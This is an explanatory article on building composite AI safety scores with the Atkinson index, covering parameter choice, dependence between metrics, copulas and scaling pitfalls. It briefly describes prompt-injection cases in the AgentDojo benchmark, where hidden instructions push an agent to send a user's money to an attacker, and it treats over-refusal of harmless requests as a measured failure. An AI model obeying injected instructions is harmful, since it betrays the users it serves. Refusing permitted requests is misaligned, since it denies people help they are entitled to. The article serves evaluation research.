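# Combining AI safety metrics into one score with the Atkinson index, and how dependence between metrics changes the result

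## What the Atkinson index measures and what it would do in a safety score

A safety evaluation of an AI model usually produces several metrics. One may measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, another how often it avoids stereotyped answers about social groups, and another how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards). Buyers and regulators often want a single number, so the evaluator has to combine the metrics into a composite score. One way to do this is with the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality from welfare economics. Its formula gives extra weight to low scores, and the evaluator chooses how much.

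Many composites are plain averages. *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), tests each model on five benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, HarmBench tests resistance to jailbreaks, and the other three, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and AnthropicRedTeam, are sets of mostly unsafe prompts. The headline figure is the mean of the five scores. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, collected the scores in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 out of 1. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on four benchmarks and 0.65 on HarmBench. A model that scored 0.91 on all five would have had the same average.

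Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found one reason such averages are so high. Across the models in a 2026 release of HELM Safety, three of the five benchmarks had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, because almost every model passed almost every item. HarmBench, with a mean of 0.67, still separated the models, but it carries only a fifth of the weight. They accept that a total can be enough for a rough ranking of overall safety, but they object to reading it as a statement about any particular behaviour, since two models with equal totals can differ sharply on one component. This objection applies to any averaging formula, because they all combine the components into one number. The choice of formula only changes how much a weak component or a badly served group of users lowers the model's score.

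### The index for a single metric

The starting point is Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*. Economists at the time mostly compared income distributions with statistical measures of spread such as the Gini index. In a memoir of the British economist, Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, credit the paper with showing that no such measure is purely statistical. Each one gives more weight to the top, the middle or the bottom of the distribution, so each contains a value judgement, whether or not its users notice. Atkinson put the judgement into a visible parameter. (Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas independently in 1969.)

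A unit is whatever receives a score. Atkinson's units were people, and their scores were incomes. In a safety evaluation, the units could be test items, users, groups of users, or whole models. A metric is one dimension of the evaluation, scaled so that higher is better.

Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains the index through an independent judge who has to say how good a whole distribution is. The judge looks for the level which, if every unit had it, would be exactly as good as the actual, uneven distribution. Atkinson named this level the equally distributed equivalent, or EDE. A judge who dislikes inequality will accept an EDE below the average, and the size of that discount is the index:

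EDE = [ (x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

A = 1 − EDE / μ

In these formulas, n is the number of units, x₁ to xₙ are their scores (all positive), μ is the ordinary average of the scores, and A is the Atkinson index. The inequality aversion, ε, is zero or greater and sets how much extra weight units with low scores receive.

The EDE is a power mean, computed by raising every score to the power 1−ε, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/(1−ε). When ε = 0, the power is 1 and the EDE is the ordinary average. When ε = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores. Square roots rise faster at low scores than at high ones, so a gain from 0.3 to 0.4 counts for more than a gain from 0.8 to 0.9. At ε = 1, the exponent 1/(1−ε) would require dividing by zero, so the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product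 of the n scores. As ε grows without limit, the EDE approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 with one group of users, 0.6 with a second and 0.3 with a third. The average is 0.6.

| Inequality aversion ε | EDE | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.182 |
| towards infinity | 0.300 | 0.500 |

At ε = 1, a judge would regard this model as no better than one that scored 0.545 with everybody. That is about 9 per cent below this model's average, and the difference is due to inequality in its scores.

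### Why the index is not the safety score

A second model that scores 0.4 with all three groups has an Atkinson index of 0, the best possible value, at every value of ε. So does a model that scores 0.01 with all three. An index of 0 means that nothing was lost to inequality, however safe or unsafe the model is. Ranking models by the index would therefore put a uniformly poor model above the first model, which serves two of the three groups better.

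The index has the same problem when all the scores change by the same proportion. If they all halve, the index doesn't change. This would be a serious defect in a safety score, but *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), which applies the index to website users in A/B tests (trials that show different users different versions of a product), counts it as an advantage because it allows comparisons between periods with different levels of activity.

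The composite score is therefore the EDE, where higher is better. It contains both the level and the spread, as a rearrangement of the second formula makes plain:

EDE = μ × (1 − A)

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) uses this identity to interpret power means as average welfare reduced for inequality. The identity also shows how much the average must rise to offset a rise in inequality. In an example of Creedy's, when the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the average has to rise by 6.67 per cent for the judge to be indifferent. (That figure is a small-change approximation; the exact one is 7.14 per cent.) *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), a study of automated decisions, points out that if two models have the same average, ranking them by the EDE and ranking them by low inequality give the same order, but models seldom have the same average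 safety score.

In the example with three groups of users, the uneven model has the higher EDE at every level of aversion in the table except the limit. The order flips between ε = 4 and ε = 5, where the uneven model's lowest score, 0.3, begins to dominate its EDE. Whether an evaluator should be that averse to inequality is a value judgement.

### Several metrics at once

Comparing units on more than one metric requires first combining each unit's scores into a single number. Decancq and Jordá (2024) do this in two steps in *Evolution of global inequality in well-being*.

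The first step combines the metrics within one unit:

Uᵢ = [ w₁·xᵢ₁^(1−β) + w₂·xᵢ₂^(1−β) + … + wₘ·xᵢₘ^(1−β) ]^(1/(1−β))

Uᵢ is the combined score of unit i, which scores xᵢ₁ on the first of m metrics, xᵢ₂ on the second, and so on. The weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1 and set how much each metric counts. The higher the substitution parameter β, the less a high score on one metric makes up for a low score on another. At β = 0, Uᵢ is the weighted average of the scores, and a high score can fully make up for a low one. At β = 1 it is their weighted geometric mean, and as β grows without limit, Uᵢ approaches the unit's lowest score.

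Gemini 2.5 Pro's five benchmark scores show how β affects the combined score. With equal weights and the model as the only unit, they combine to 0.91 at β = 0 (the arithmetic mean), 0.90 at β = 1 (the geometric mean) and 0.84 at β = 5, and the result approaches 0.65 as β goes to infinity. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, a common suggestion for such composites, barely changes the score here.

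The second step is the one-metric formula again, with the combined scores in place of the single scores:

EDE = [ (U₁^(1−ε) + U₂^(1−ε) + … + Uₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

I = 1 − EDE / U(μ₁, μ₂, …, μₘ)

Here μ₁ to μₘ are the averages of the m metrics over all units, U(μ₁, …, μₘ) is the combined score of an imaginary unit with average scores on every metric, and I is the multidimensional Atkinson index. Decancq and Jordá's version also includes functions that convert dollars and years into numbers between 0 and 1. Metrics already on that scale do not need them.

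The multidimensional index measures the loss relative to a world in which every unit had average scores. Uneven scores within a unit add to this loss, as do differences between units, so the index can be above zero even when all units are equally well served. Suppose the model scores 0.9 on the first metric and 0.3 on the second for one user, and the reverse for another. At β = 1 and equal weights, both users have a combined score of 0.52. The average unit scores 0.6 on both metrics and has a combined score of 0.6, so the index is 0.13.

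### Marginal distributions, dependence and copulas

A benchmark report normally shows each metric separately, such as the number of items passed or an average score. A metric's marginal distribution is the distribution of its scores over the units, ignoring the other metrics. Marginal distributions don't show whether units that score low on one metric also tend to score low on another. This dependence between metrics is positive if high scores on one tend to go with high scores on the other, and negative if they tend to go with low scores.

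Grothe, Kächele and Schmid (2022) illustrate the point in *A multivariate extension of the Lorenz curve based on copulas* with three imaginary societies of five people. In each society, the five incomes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so are the five wealth values. The societies differ only in how income and wealth are paired. In the first, each person has the same rank in wealth as in income. In the second, income and wealth are almost unrelated. In the third, the wealth ranking is the reverse of the income ranking, so income and wealth offset each other. All three societies have the same marginal distributions, but few people would call them equally unequal.

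We can extend the three-group example in the same way by adding a second metric that also takes the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, weighting the two metrics equally, and setting β = 0 and ε = 2.

| Dependence | Pairs of scores | Combined scores U | EDE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comonotonic | 0.9 with 0.9, 0.6 with 0.6, 0.3 with 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.491 | 0.182 |
| Independent | all nine pairings, equally often | 0.9, 0.75, 0.75, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.45, 0.45, 0.3 | 0.544 | 0.094 |
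| Countermonotonic | 0.9 with 0.3, 0.6 with 0.6, 0.3 with 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |

An evaluator with only the two separate sets of results could not tell the rows apart, and the composite score could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.60. Positive dependence lowers the score with these parameters, but raises it when β is larger than ε.

The rows differ in their copula, the function that joins marginal distributions into a joint distribution. If we replace every score with its rank position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the copula describes how positions on the different metrics are paired. In symbols, the share of units that score at most x₁ on the first metric and at most x₂ on the second is C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)), where C is the copula, F₁(x₁) is the share that score at most x₁ on the first metric alone, and F₂(x₂) is the corresponding share for the second. Because the copula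 depends only on rank positions, stretching or squeezing a metric's scale doesn't change it as long as the units stay in the same order.

The rows of the table correspond to standard copulas, where u₁ and u₂ are the two shares. Under independence, a unit's position on one metric gives no information about its position on the other, and C is the product u₁ × u₂. Comonotonic metrics rank the units in the same order, and C is the smaller of u₁ and u₂. Countermonotonic metrics rank the units in opposite orders, and C is u₁ + u₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. This last case exists only for two metrics, because if a second metric reverses the order of the first and a third reverses the order of the second, the third agrees with the first. Grothe and colleagues note that a joint distribution has exactly one copula if the scores on every metric vary continuously. Pass/fail benchmark items produce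 many ties, and then more than one copula can fit the same joint distribution.

### From human well-being to AI

The two-step index comes from research on human well-being. In Decancq and Jordá's study, the units are people and the metrics are income, length of life and years of schooling, in 78 countries with about 80 per cent of the world's population. They had estimates of how each outcome was distributed, but no worldwide data on how the three were related within individual lives. So they computed the index once under independence and once under comonotonicity, and took the two results as bounds. This required assuming that there is no substantial negative dependence between the outcomes, which they defend with evidence that people with more income and education also tend to be healthier. There is no such general evidence for safety metrics, and some of them are negatively related, according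 to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

Machine-learning researchers already use the one-metric index, mostly to study fairness. *From Efficiency to Equity* (2024) lists it among several measures of how unevenly a model that predicts people's preferences performs across users. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that outline brain tumours in scans, and calculated the Atkinson index and six other inequality measures across patients. It ranked the models separately on performance and equity, then blended the two rankings under five weightings, from 90/10 to 10/90. An EDE would combine performance and equity in one formula and preserve the size of the differences between models, which rankings discard.

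Work on several dimensions at once is rarer and has other aims. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) comes closest. It applies multidimensional versions of the Gini index to 1,498 recorded AI incidents, each rated for severity on ten kinds of harm, to identify which kinds deserve attention first. It does not score models.

Researchers have separately applied copulas to AI evaluation. *CopRoute* (2026) uses them to decide which language model should handle a query. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the most extreme possible copulas to bound the chance that every part of a multi-part AI agent works. For four parts that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, the lower bound is zero, which is correct but uninformative.

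No safety benchmark in the preprint literature appears to combine its metrics with the two-step index or to report copula bounds on a composite, though an evaluator could have done so on its own website. Part of the difficulty may be that safety metrics lack an obvious shared unit. Well-being metrics can be linked by person, since each person has an income, a lifespan and an education. HELM Safety's five benchmarks use different prompts, so no test item has a score on more than one of them.

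## Choosing the units and the order of aggregation

An evaluator can lay out test results as a table with one row for each unit and one column for each metric. The benchmarks determine the columns, but the evaluator chooses the rows, and that choice determines what the composite score means. For example, the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have an EDE of 0.545 at ε = 1. If the rows are test items, this figure describes how evenly one model performs over a test. If they are groups of users, it describes how well one model serves its users, with extra weight on the group it serves worst. If they are models, it describes the market as a whole rather than any single model.

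### What can serve as a unit

Test items are the easiest units to obtain because every benchmark has them. But most safety benchmarks mark each item only as passed or failed, so inequality aversion adds little information beyond the pass rate. If a share p of the items score 1 and the rest score 0, the EDE on that metric is p^(1/(1−ε)) for any ε below 1, or p² at ε = 0.5. Two models with the same pass rate therefore get the same EDE, whichever items they fail.

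A coarser unit can change the result a good deal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. It uses 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, with 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about video games. GPT-4 complied fully with 91.6 per cent of them. At ε = 0.5, its EDE is 0.84 with prompts as units and 0.91 with types as units. The second figure is higher because averaging within a type lets successes make up for failures, so only the differences between types count as inequality. Most of that inequality came from the prompts about the private details of fictional characters, where GPT-4 complied fully with 44 per cent, compared with at least 88 per cent for every other type.

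It is also unclear why unevenness across items should count against a model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the results of 102 language models on six capability benchmarks to estimate each item's difficulty and how well it discriminates, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. Items differed in both, and many that discriminated poorly had wrong labels. An evaluator who is averse to inequality across items gives the most weight to the items with the lowest scores, and some of those scores will be low because of mistakes in the benchmark. Atkinson's judge cared about poor people for their own sake, but nobody is wronged when one test item is harder than another, so a positive ε has to be justified by the situations of real use that the items stand for.

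That case is direct when the units are users. The fullest example so far is *Fairboard*, the brain-tumour study. Ruffle and colleagues started with 648 patients from two American datasets and dropped 72 whose reference scans had only swelling marked. They ran the 18 models, nearly all from a yearly competition between 2018 and 2023, on the remaining 576 patients. They graded each model's outlines with seven performance metrics in four regions of the tumour, giving 28 scores per patient. For each model and each of the 28 scores, they then calculated the Atkinson index across patients, with ε = 0.5.

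Newer and more accurate models also tended to be more equitable. The model that ranked first for performance also ranked first for equity, and the same four models ranked highest under all five weightings of the two. The relationship was imperfect, and Ruffle and colleagues stress that no model guarantees equity. They also estimated that differences between patients accounted for 31 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the score, and differences between models for 4 to 22 per cent. An average over patients therefore hides the larger source of variation. Some of that variation may reflect how difficult the tumour was rather than a flaw in the models. Patients who had only a biopsy got worse outlines than patients whose surgeons had removed the whole visible tumour, possibly because tumours with blurred edges are hard both to remove and to outline. Since all the models were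 tested on the same patients, differences in the index between models are more informative than its level.

*Fairboard* computes 28 separate one-metric indexes for each model instead of the two-step index. It never combines a patient's scores across metrics, so its rankings don't show whether the patients with poor outlines on one measure also have poor outlines on the rest. Readers could check this with the scores that Ruffle and colleagues have published, because every patient has a score on nearly every measure.

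If single users provide too little data, the evaluator can use groups. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), which covers software that recommends products or films, calculates the index both across individual users and between groups. For the calculation between groups, it represents each group by its own EDE, weighted by the group's size. If ε is the same within and between groups, this method gives exactly the same overall EDE as calculating it across individual users. Using each group's average instead would leave out all inequality inside the groups.

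Models are the third possible unit. An index across models measures how unequal they are in safety. A regulator might use it to see whether the worst products are catching up with the best, but it cannot help a buyer. Adding one very unsafe model lowers the EDE across models without making any other model less safe, and the index can rise when the safest model improves.

Finally, the data may contain no units. Many reports give only one average per metric for each model, so the model's table has a single row. The second step then raises one combined score to the power 1−ε and reverses the operation. This leaves the score unchanged, so ε has no effect. There is no joint distribution and no dependence, and the evaluator chooses only β and the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro's five benchmark averages were an example. The OECD's Better Life Index has the same structure. Decancq (2015), in *Measuring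 Multidimensional Inequality in the OECD Member Countries*, objects that it relies only on national figures and so cannot respond to how well-being is distributed within a country. A composite of benchmark averages likewise cannot respond to how a model's results are distributed across units. It can still be useful, but it is a weighted mean of some kind, and calling it an Atkinson score would wrongly suggest that it gives extra weight to badly served users.

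### Metrics first or units first

If the table has more than one row, the evaluator can combine its scores in two orders. Suppose two imaginary models have the following scores on three topics.

| Topic | Model A, refuses harmful requests | Model A, answers harmless requests | Model B, refuses harmful requests | Model B, answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
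| Fraud | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Privacy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Both models have the same three scores in each column. In Model A, strength on one metric goes with weakness on the other. Model B does well on both metrics for weapons and poorly on both for privacy.

The evaluator can go down the columns first, averaging each metric and then combining the averages, which gives U(μ₁, μ₂). The evaluator can also go along the rows first, combining the two scores within each topic and then taking the EDE over topics. An intermediate version goes down the columns first but takes the EDE of each column instead of its average.

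| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average each metric, then combine (β = 0) | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| EDE of each metric (ε = 1), then combine (β = 0) | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Combine within each topic (β = 0), then EDE over topics (ε = 1) | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Either order, with β = 1 and ε = 1 | 0.653 | 0.653 |

Only the third procedure separates the models. The first averages the metrics, which discards both the spread and the dependence. The second keeps the spread within each metric but ignores which scores belong to the same topic. The third combines scores within topics first, which keeps the dependence, and Model B loses 0.026 because its weaknesses are concentrated in one topic. The two-step index from the previous section takes its numerator from the third row of the table and its denominator from the first. The index is about 0.04 for Model B and almost zero for Model A.

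Welfare economists have argued for combining each row first. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, regard working out each person's overall deprivation and then adding up over people as the conceptually sound procedure. Researchers who have only aggregate data must often combine each column first, and Dutta and colleagues prove that the two orders always give the same answer only under "extremely stringent conditions". Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2012), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, argue that all column-first procedures are seriously flawed.

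The objection is strongest when the rows are people. If a user gets dangerous advice once and a needless refusal the next time, it is reasonable to ask how bad that user's experience is as a whole. When the rows are topics, as in the example, there may be no one who experiences the whole row. An evaluator might still prefer the row-first order there, because a topic in which a model fails in both directions points to a specific defect, but this is an engineering reason rather than a fairness one.

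### The inequality-adjusted Human Development Index

The best-known composite index whose designers faced this choice is the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published for 169 countries in its 2025 report. The ordinary Human Development Index combines a country's average life expectancy, schooling and income, so two countries with the same averages get the same value however unequal they are. Alkire and Foster (2010), in *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI)*, proposed a version that also reflects how these are distributed within a country.

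Alkire and Foster start with a table like the one above, with people as rows and the three outcomes as columns, all on a common scale. They apply Atkinson's EDE in both directions with the same parameter. The order then makes no difference, a property they call path independence. The first step ends by raising its result to the power 1/(1−ε), and the second begins by raising it to the power 1−ε, so the two operations cancel and leave a single power mean of all the entries in the table. If the two steps use different parameters, the powers don't cancel, and they note that the designer would then have to choose an order and defend it.

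Path independence has a large practical benefit, which they mention in a note. Data on income, health and education seldom come from the same survey. If the order of aggregation doesn't matter, a statistician can process the data on each one separately, from whatever source is available, and still read the result as an average over individual lives.

UNDP follows this design with ε = 1, so every mean is geometric. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) describe three steps: measure the Atkinson index of each outcome, reduce the country's average on that outcome by the same proportion, and take the geometric mean of the three reduced averages. In Nepal the reductions are 15 per cent for life expectancy, 40 per cent for education and 32 per cent for income, and they lower the country's value from 0.622 to 0.437. The three outcomes aren't all measured on the same people, because the figures for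 schooling and income describe actual people, while the spread of life expectancy comes from life tables for a hypothetical group.

The drawback is that the index cannot respond to overlapping disadvantage. A country where the poorest people are also the least educated and the first to die gets the same value as one where these disadvantages fall on different people. UNDP calls this the index's main disadvantage and adds that a remedy would require all the data for each individual to come from one survey, which many countries don't have. But even a perfect survey would produce the same number if both steps used the same parameter, as the last row of the table above illustrates. UNDP's older *Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) more precisely attributes the problem to both the data limitations and the construction of the index.

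In an earlier paper, Decancq found that the dependence between three dimensions of well-being in Russia increased significantly between 1995 and 2003, and pointed out that composites built from one summary per dimension cannot show this increase.

An evaluator who sets β equal to ε gets the same convenience for safety metrics, with the same drawback. The choice is defensible when the metrics come from separate benchmarks, provided that the report states that overlap has no effect on the score. Decancq and Jordá instead kept an index that responds to dependence, so they needed bounds.

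### Why safety metrics rarely share a unit

In well-being research, joint data are missing mostly because surveys are expensive. For safety metrics, the obstacle is logical, because no single prompt can test both refusal of harm and avoidance of over-refusal. A model should refuse harmful prompts, which test the first, and answer harmless prompts, which test the second. In a table of prompts by metrics, every row therefore has a gap that further testing cannot fill.

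Many benchmarks contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two such benchmarks: AdvBench, which has only harmful instructions, and OR-Bench, which has only harmless prompts meant to provoke over-refusal. It also uses TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which pair harmful prompts with harmless ones.

The evaluator can avoid this obstacle by grading the content of the response instead of the decision to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, partly because many requests are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses and it is unclear whether a refusal would be correct. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four responses to each, and had a model grade every response for both safety (0 or 1) and helpfulness (1 to 4). With four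 responses per prompt, a prompt's safety score can also fall between 0 and 1, which makes prompts more usable as units.

In training, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, to get the reward for a response. This is a row-first combination, and it ranks responses in the same order as the equally weighted geometric mean (β = 1). In the evaluation, they report helpfulness only for safe responses, to avoid mixing the two qualities. Readers can still calculate the average product from the published figures by rescaling helpfulness to a 0-to-1 scale and multiplying its average by the share of responses that were safe. But the paper groups results by the apparent intent of the prompt and doesn't give scores for individual prompts or users, so readers can't calculate an EDE over either.

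### Test designs that restore the pairing

If the metrics concern refusal, the smallest unit an evaluator can use is a matched pair of prompts, one safe and one unsafe. For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues created 200 unsafe prompts by making minimal edits to their safe ones, so that a request to kill a Python process became a request to kill a person. In six of the ten prompt types, each safe prompt has its own unsafe counterpart, which gives 150 pairs. In the other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is matched with two safe ones. An evaluator could average the scores of those two safe prompts and would then have 200 units in total, each with a score on both metrics. However, Röttger and colleagues warn that the unsafe prompts are there mainly to check the findings on the safe ones and are not a comprehensive test of safety.

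Scoring prompts in pairs reveals a failure that separate averages hide. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both prompts in the example, and a model with no safeguards will comply with both. Each gets one prompt right and the other wrong, so neither result shows that the model can distinguish the two requests. Such a pair has a combined score of 0.5 at β = 0 and 0 at β = 1 or above, where only pairs with two correct responses add to the model's score.

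Evaluators can also add missing harmless counterparts to an existing benchmark. *Membrane* (2026) describes matching harmful prompts with similar harmless ones as the established method for testing over-refusal. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, includes harmless counterparts, but HarmBench does not, so the researchers had a language model write one for each of its harmful requests. *The Safety Operator* (2026) started from 100 pairs in an existing benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 more. The instructions ruled out harmless prompts with an openly protective purpose, such as asking how to prevent an attack, because models almost never refuse those. The new harmless prompts share sensitive keywords with their harmful partners, and models refused about 18 to 20 per cent of them.

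This control over the pairs is also a weakness. A benchmark designer decides which prompts belong together, whereas income and schooling belong together because the same person has both. A different matching rule would produce a different dependence from the same model, so any estimate of dependence from matched prompts partly reflects the rule used.

Agent tasks avoid this problem, since one run can succeed or fail in several respects. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker, spread across office work, Slack, travel and banking. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed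 the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The unit is the case, and each case has both a utility score and a security score without any matching of prompts.

Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as completing the user's task without any adversarial side effects, so a successful attack can count against both metrics and create positive dependence by definition. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses a later version of the benchmark, describes the same metric as success at the user's task and notes that the metrics are "not mutually exclusive". An agent may pay the bill and also send the attacker money. To measure dependence, the evaluator should record separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. The choice of units also affects how much weight each setting receives. Office work supplied 240 of the original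 629 cases (38 per cent) and 560 of the 949 in the later version (59 per cent). If cases are the units, this shift alone could change a model's EDE between versions. Using the four settings as units would prevent this.

The remaining option is to group separate prompts by topic, as in the example of Models A and B. Each topic gets one average for its harmful prompts and another for its harmless ones, so the prompts don't have to be paired. This works with almost any benchmark that labels its prompts, but it measures dependence across topics instead of across pairs. A model may be stricter with some requests than with others, which produces negative dependence across pairs, and also be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in some topics than in others, which produces positive dependence across topics.

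Scores for small topics are also noisy. The 200 new pairs in *The Safety Operator* include 46 on fraud and deception but only 8 on violations of privacy, where one extra refusal moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. Inequality aversion gives the most weight to the lowest score, which is quite likely to come from a small group and be low by chance. Weighting groups by size, as *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* does for this reason, reduces the effect. It also reduces the influence of small groups that really do have low scores, so collecting more prompts for them is better where possible.

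## Putting the metrics on a usable scale

Once the evaluator has chosen the rows and columns of the table, the numbers in it must meet three conditions. Higher must always be better, scores must be positive, and zero must mean a complete absence of what the metric measures, as it does for income. The Atkinson formula compares scores as ratios, and a score of 0.8 is twice as good as 0.4 only if the metric meets this last condition.

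### Direction

Many safety metrics measure failure, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed, so lower is better. The same is true of two of *Fairboard*'s seven performance metrics, which measure the distance between a model's outline of a tumour and the expert's. The formula gives the most weight to the smallest numbers, so applying it to raw distances would give the most weight to the patients with the best outlines. Another of the seven metrics avoids this by measuring the share of the model's outline that lies within 1 mm of the expert's. Some bias scores run from −1 to 1 and are best at 0, and an evaluator could replace such a score b with 1 − |b|.

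Subtracting a failure rate from 1 gives a success rate, but this can change which of two distributions counts as more unequal. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022) call this the consistency problem in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*. Suppose two models each serve two groups of users, and ε = 1.

| | Success rates | Index of success rates | Index of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
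| Model C | 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.255 |
| Model D | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Model C is the more equal of the two models when measured by successes, but far less equal when measured by failures, because its second group has five times as many failures as its first. Permanyer and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one measure over the other. A composite safety score has to use success rates, because giving extra weight to low numbers only makes sense if low numbers are bad. But an evaluator who wants to claim that a model treats groups equally should also check the failure rates.

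They also describe a boundary problem that affects any metric with a maximum. When the average is close to the maximum, the scores have little room to differ. At ε = 0.5, the index of a metric between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1 − μ, so a model that averages 0.95 cannot have an index above 0.05, while one that averages 0.60 can reach 0.40. They correct for this by dividing the measured inequality by the largest value possible at the same average. When they applied this correction to the Gini index for child survival and education across countries, the ordinary Gini fell steadily as the averages rose, but the adjusted Gini increased in periods when the averages were near their upper limit. The EDE doesn't need this adjustment, because it includes the average. The problem arises when someone reads a falling index as evidence that a safer model has also become fairer.

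### Which changes of scale are harmless

Multiplying every score by the same constant, such as by converting them all to percentages, does not change the index or the ranking of models by EDE.

Multiplying each metric by its own constant is riskier. If kⱼ is the constant for metric j, its term in the first-step formula becomes

wⱼ·(kⱼ·xᵢⱼ)^(1−β) = (wⱼ·kⱼ^(1−β))·xᵢⱼ^(1−β)

Changing a metric's scale therefore works like changing its weight. At β = 0, a metric accidentally left in percentages counts 100 times as much as it should, and at β = 0.5 it counts 10 times as much. The constant drops out of the comparison only at β = 1, where the combined score is a geometric mean and rescaling a metric multiplies every unit's score by the same factor. Decancq and Jordá describe the trade-off at β = 1 with equal weights, where a 1 per cent loss on one metric offsets a 1 per cent gain on another. Rescaling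 doesn't affect this trade-off, because percentage changes don't depend on the scale.

For example, suppose Model E scores 0.90 and 0.60 on two metrics, and Model F scores 0.70 and 0.75. At β = 0, Model E leads by 0.750 to 0.725, but if the second metric is converted to percentages, Model F leads by 37.9 to 30.5. At β = 1, Model E leads on both scales.

Adding a constant to every score changes the Atkinson index at any β or ε above zero, because it is a relative index. Economists distinguish relative indices, which don't change when every value is multiplied by the same positive number, from absolute indices, which don't change when the same amount is added to every value. *Multidimensional Generalizations of the Relative and Absolute Inequality Indexes* (Tsui, 1995) derives both classes for several outcomes at once from different axioms about scale.

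Min-max normalisation, a common way to put metrics on one scale, changes which score counts as zero. For each metric, it subtracts the lowest score in the comparison and divides by the range, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose scores on both metrics range from 0.5 to 1 across all the models compared, and β = 1.

| Scale | Model E | Combined | Model F | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
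| Original | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.735 | 0.70 and 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Min-max | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.447 |

The shift reverses the order of the two models. Model E's score on the second metric falls from 80 per cent of Model F's to 40 per cent. If somebody adds a third model that scores 0 on both metrics, the minimum drops to 0, the original scores return, and Model E leads again, even though neither E nor F has changed. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the scale's two end points in advance instead of taking them from the models' scores.

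A raw score of zero is sometimes not the best zero point for the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25 per cent, so an evaluator could reasonably subtract 0.25 from each score and divide by 0.75. This also shifts the zero, but for a stated reason that doesn't depend on which models are compared. Models that do worse than guessing would get negative scores, which the formula cannot handle, so the evaluator would have to raise them to zero or slightly above it.

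Curved transformations, such as logarithms, have even larger effects. In Decancq and Jordá's data for 1980, the Atkinson index of world income at ε = 0.5 was 0.439 for incomes in dollars and 0.010 for their logarithms. Between 1980 and 2015 the index fell by 36 per cent for dollars and by about 60 per cent for logarithms, so both the level of inequality and its trend depended on the scale.

### Zeros and floors

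If β is 1 or more, a genuine zero on one metric makes a unit's combined score zero, however good its other scores are. If ε is 1 or more, one unit with a combined score of zero makes the whole EDE zero. The effect is milder when these parameters are below 1. For example, at β = 0.5, nine scores of 1 and one of 0 combine to 0.81.

Some researchers avoid the collapse by replacing zeros with a small positive number, called a floor. Ruffle and colleagues shifted the minimum to one millionth for inequality measures that cannot take zeros, although the Atkinson index can take them at their setting of ε = 0.5. With a geometric mean, the size of the floor can affect the result more than any real score does.

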